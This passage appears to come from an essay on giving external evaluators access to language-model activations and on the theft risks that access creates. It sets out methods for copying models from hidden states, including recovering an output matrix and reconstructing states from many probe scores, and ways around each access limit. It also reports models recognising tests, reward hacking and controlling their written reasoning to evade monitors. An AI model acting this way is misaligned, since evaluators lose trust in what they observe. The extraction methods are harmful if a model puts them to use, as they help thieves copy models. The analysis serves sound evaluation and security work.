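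An attacker with access to hidden states would have more data for training a copy. Tamber and colleagues sent OpenAI 677 million tokens, and one layer of a text-generating model would return 74 times as many vectors for them as the embedding endpoint did, though vectors for neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information.

The thief could also start from a strong open-weight model, just as Tamber and colleagues started from BERT.

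Trusting the evaluators does not remove the risk, because someone else can steal their credentials. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A key that gave access to an unreleased model's activations would have been much more valuable to them.

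Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers could use compromised access to steal weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors, and that interfaces exposing a model's internals may carry the greatest risk. However, they group access to activations with access to fine-tuning and weights. Someone who can only read activations cannot insert a backdoor, so each type of access needs its own risk assessment.

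### Where the comparison breaks down

The attacks on encoders copied a narrow ability, since an encoder can sort or search texts but cannot write them. The copies also lost the most performance on hard tasks, as the copy of Cohere's encoder did on fact-checking. People pay for the most advanced text-writing models because of what they can do on hard tasks, so a copy that failed at those tasks might be no better than a free model.

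Evaluators are also much easier to control than customers of an embedding endpoint, because they are few, known to the company and under contract. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee on the project and provides the devices they use on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

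Chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, may be easier for an evaluator to misuse than activations. Transluce will see them in raw form, and a rival can train a model directly on such text. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training several smaller models this way on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its own reasoning model, R1. A company that shows evaluators chains of thought, source code and training data has already accepted a considerable risk of copying.

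Companies also worry about secrets that others could exploit without copying a model, and limits on activations would not protect those. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

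### Could hidden states yield a copy that writes text?

None of the theft studies described here copied a text-writing model's abilities from hidden states alone. In principle, a thief could do it in two steps. The first, as in stealing an encoder, is to train a network to reproduce the target's last-layer hidden state *h*ᵢ at every position in a large collection of texts.

The second step turns those hidden states into words. If the thief also sees which token *y*ᵢ the target writes next at each position, they can estimate the output matrix by minimising

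$$-\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}\cdot h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k\cdot h_i)}$$

where *w*ₖ is the matrix's row for token *k*. If the target picks its tokens at random according to its own probabilities, this estimate approaches the real matrix as the number of examples grows, apart from a constant vector added to every row, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Rare tokens would need a great many examples. With hidden states from a middle layer, the thief would have to supply all the later layers as well, perhaps by adapting those of an open model.

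Small errors matter more in generating text than in classification, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the copy chose the same token as the target 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 500-token answer exactly in only about 0.7% of cases (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Many of the other answers could be just as good, so only tests on real tasks would show how much ability the copy had lost.

Developers already train networks on hidden states when they compress or speed up their own models. *FitNets* (2014) first trained part of a small image classifier to reproduce the activations of a larger one's middle layer, then trained the whole network on the larger one's outputs and the correct labels. *EAGLE* (2024) comes closer to copying a language model. It trains a small network to predict the next hidden state in the model's last layer, and uses the model's output matrix to turn that prediction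 into a draft token. The full model then checks the draft. But the small network can't work alone, because it needs the full model's hidden states for earlier tokens as input.

These methods show that hidden states are useful for training, but both also use other information from the original model. It is unknown how much of a leading model's ability a thief could get from its hidden states. Researchers could test this safely with open models by training one copy on a model's text and another on the same text plus its hidden states, then comparing the two on difficult tasks. The difference would measure the added risk from activations, which a company needs to know when deciding on access.

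### The argument for deep access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors learn too little from a model's inputs and outputs alone. With access to its weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, look for the causes of a failure, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

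The case has become stronger since then, because models increasingly recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which signs of test recognition in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model that behaves well because it expects a test can mislead an evaluator who sees only its behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that serious problems can arise long before a model is finished, while outsiders have usually tested the finished version.

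Activations may reveal information that isn't visible in a model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes to detect it. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, often a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state.

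Evaluators can get some of this benefit by reading the model's chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues report that, in METR's tests, monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read the reasoning and 52% when they could not. But they also report that OpenAI's Astra is better than an earlier model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing tasks without written reasoning. If this continues, evaluators will need activations more.

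Supporters of deep access would not offer it to every customer. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, including APIs that let auditors run their methods without receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work for the most sensitive systems, because remote access requires the company to expose credentials or other information over the internet. On site, the company can log what evaluators do, give them only the permissions they need, and check material before it leaves. These measures control who sees the activations and what they take away, so the company can still provide accurate activations.

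### Limits on coverage and added noise

B4B adds noise when an account's queries cover a large part of the embedding space, but interpretability research often needs such broad coverage. One common method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Google DeepMind trained each autoencoder in *Gemma Scope* (2024) on activations from at least 4 billion tokens. That is more than 400 times as many vectors as Tamber and colleagues used to copy an encoder, so a researcher using this method would reach a limit on volume or coverage before someone stealing an encoder would.

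The effect of noise depends on the method. Suppose a probe's weights form a vector of length 1, and its average scores for honest and deceptive answers differ by 2. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the hidden state changes the score by only about 0.1, so the probe still works.

Activation patching is more sensitive to the noise. To find out what a hidden state contributes, the researcher copies it from one run of the model into another and watches how the output changes. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the same noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √4096, or 6.4. The researcher would insert all of that noise along with the copied state and could mistake its effects for those of the state.

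### Secret transformations for each user

A provider could rotate all hidden states by a secret matrix *R* that is different for each account. A probe with weights *w* would work as well as before, because rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$$

For example, the probe (1, 1) gives the hidden state (2, 1) a score of 3. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the score is still 3.

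The rotation would hinder other work. It mixes the individual activation values, so nobody could study single neurons. Two teams using the same model could not exchange probes or check each other's results without a way to translate between their accounts' rotations. The provider would also have to keep each account's rotation the same across checkpoints, or researchers could not follow a feature through training.

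Rotating the hidden states is a poor trade, because it does not stop a thief with one account. The thief can train a copy to produce the rotated states and fit an output matrix to them. B4B uses transformations mainly to stop attackers from combining outputs from several accounts, and a company that knows each evaluator by name can prevent that with a contract and its access logs.

### Watermarks

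Watermarks in the returned vectors would interfere directly with the research. Even SemMark, one of the gentler ones, changes a marked text embedding by roughly a quarter to a third of its length. A researcher could mistake the watermark for a feature of the model. EmbMarker's trigger words would be especially misleading because they would look like words that the model reacts strongly to.

A watermark trained into the model would avoid this, because the activations would be genuine. But the evaluators would then be studying a slightly altered model, unless the company used the watermarked version everywhere. Dataset inference needs no alteration, so it is the most compatible with interpretability work. The tests described earlier covered copied image encoders, and it is unclear whether they would work on a language model trained on another model's hidden states.

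### Returning only summaries

A service could keep the activations private and return only a probe's score for each text. This suits routine monitoring, where the evaluator already knows what to look for. Returning a yes-or-no warning instead of a score would reveal even less.

The limit fails if users can choose as many probes as they like. For the hidden state (2, 1), the probe (1, 1) returns 3 and the probe (1, −1) returns 1. Half their sum is 2 and half their difference is 1, which gives the hidden state. Similarly, 4,096 independent probes recover a hidden state of 4,096 numbers exactly. The provider would have to restrict how many different probes a user can run on the same text.

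Summaries also work poorly for exploration. Someone has to train the first probe on full activations, and an evaluator looking for an unexpected problem cannot know in advance which summary would reveal it.

### Running the researcher's code on the provider's machines

A service can let researchers work with exact activations without sending them out by running the researchers' programs on its own servers, as NDIF does. These programs can read hidden states, patch them and train probes. NDIF also lets users download raw activations because its models are open, but the operator of a closed model could release only approved results.

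For ordinary probes, a provider could let small results through with little checking and stop bulk downloads, because a probe is much smaller than a set of activations. One layer of activations for 677 million tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, takes up about 5.5 terabytes. A probe with 4,096 weights at 32 bits each takes up 16 kilobytes.

But a thief who can run any program could train the copy on the server and take only the finished network. At 16 bits per weight, a copy the size of BERT base, with 110 million weights, takes up 220 megabytes. A sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for the same hidden states has some 134 million weights and takes up 268 megabytes. The provider therefore can't tell a legitimate research tool from a copied encoder by file size alone. It would have to inspect the code or keep large trained networks on its own machines, where the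 researcher could still use them.

A company that inspects the evaluator's code learns which tests are coming and could train its model to pass them. The evaluator also has to trust that the server is running the same model the company uses. An agreement could limit who at the company may read the code and bar them from using it in training. On-site evaluators could check the model's identity against internal records, which remote users could not do.
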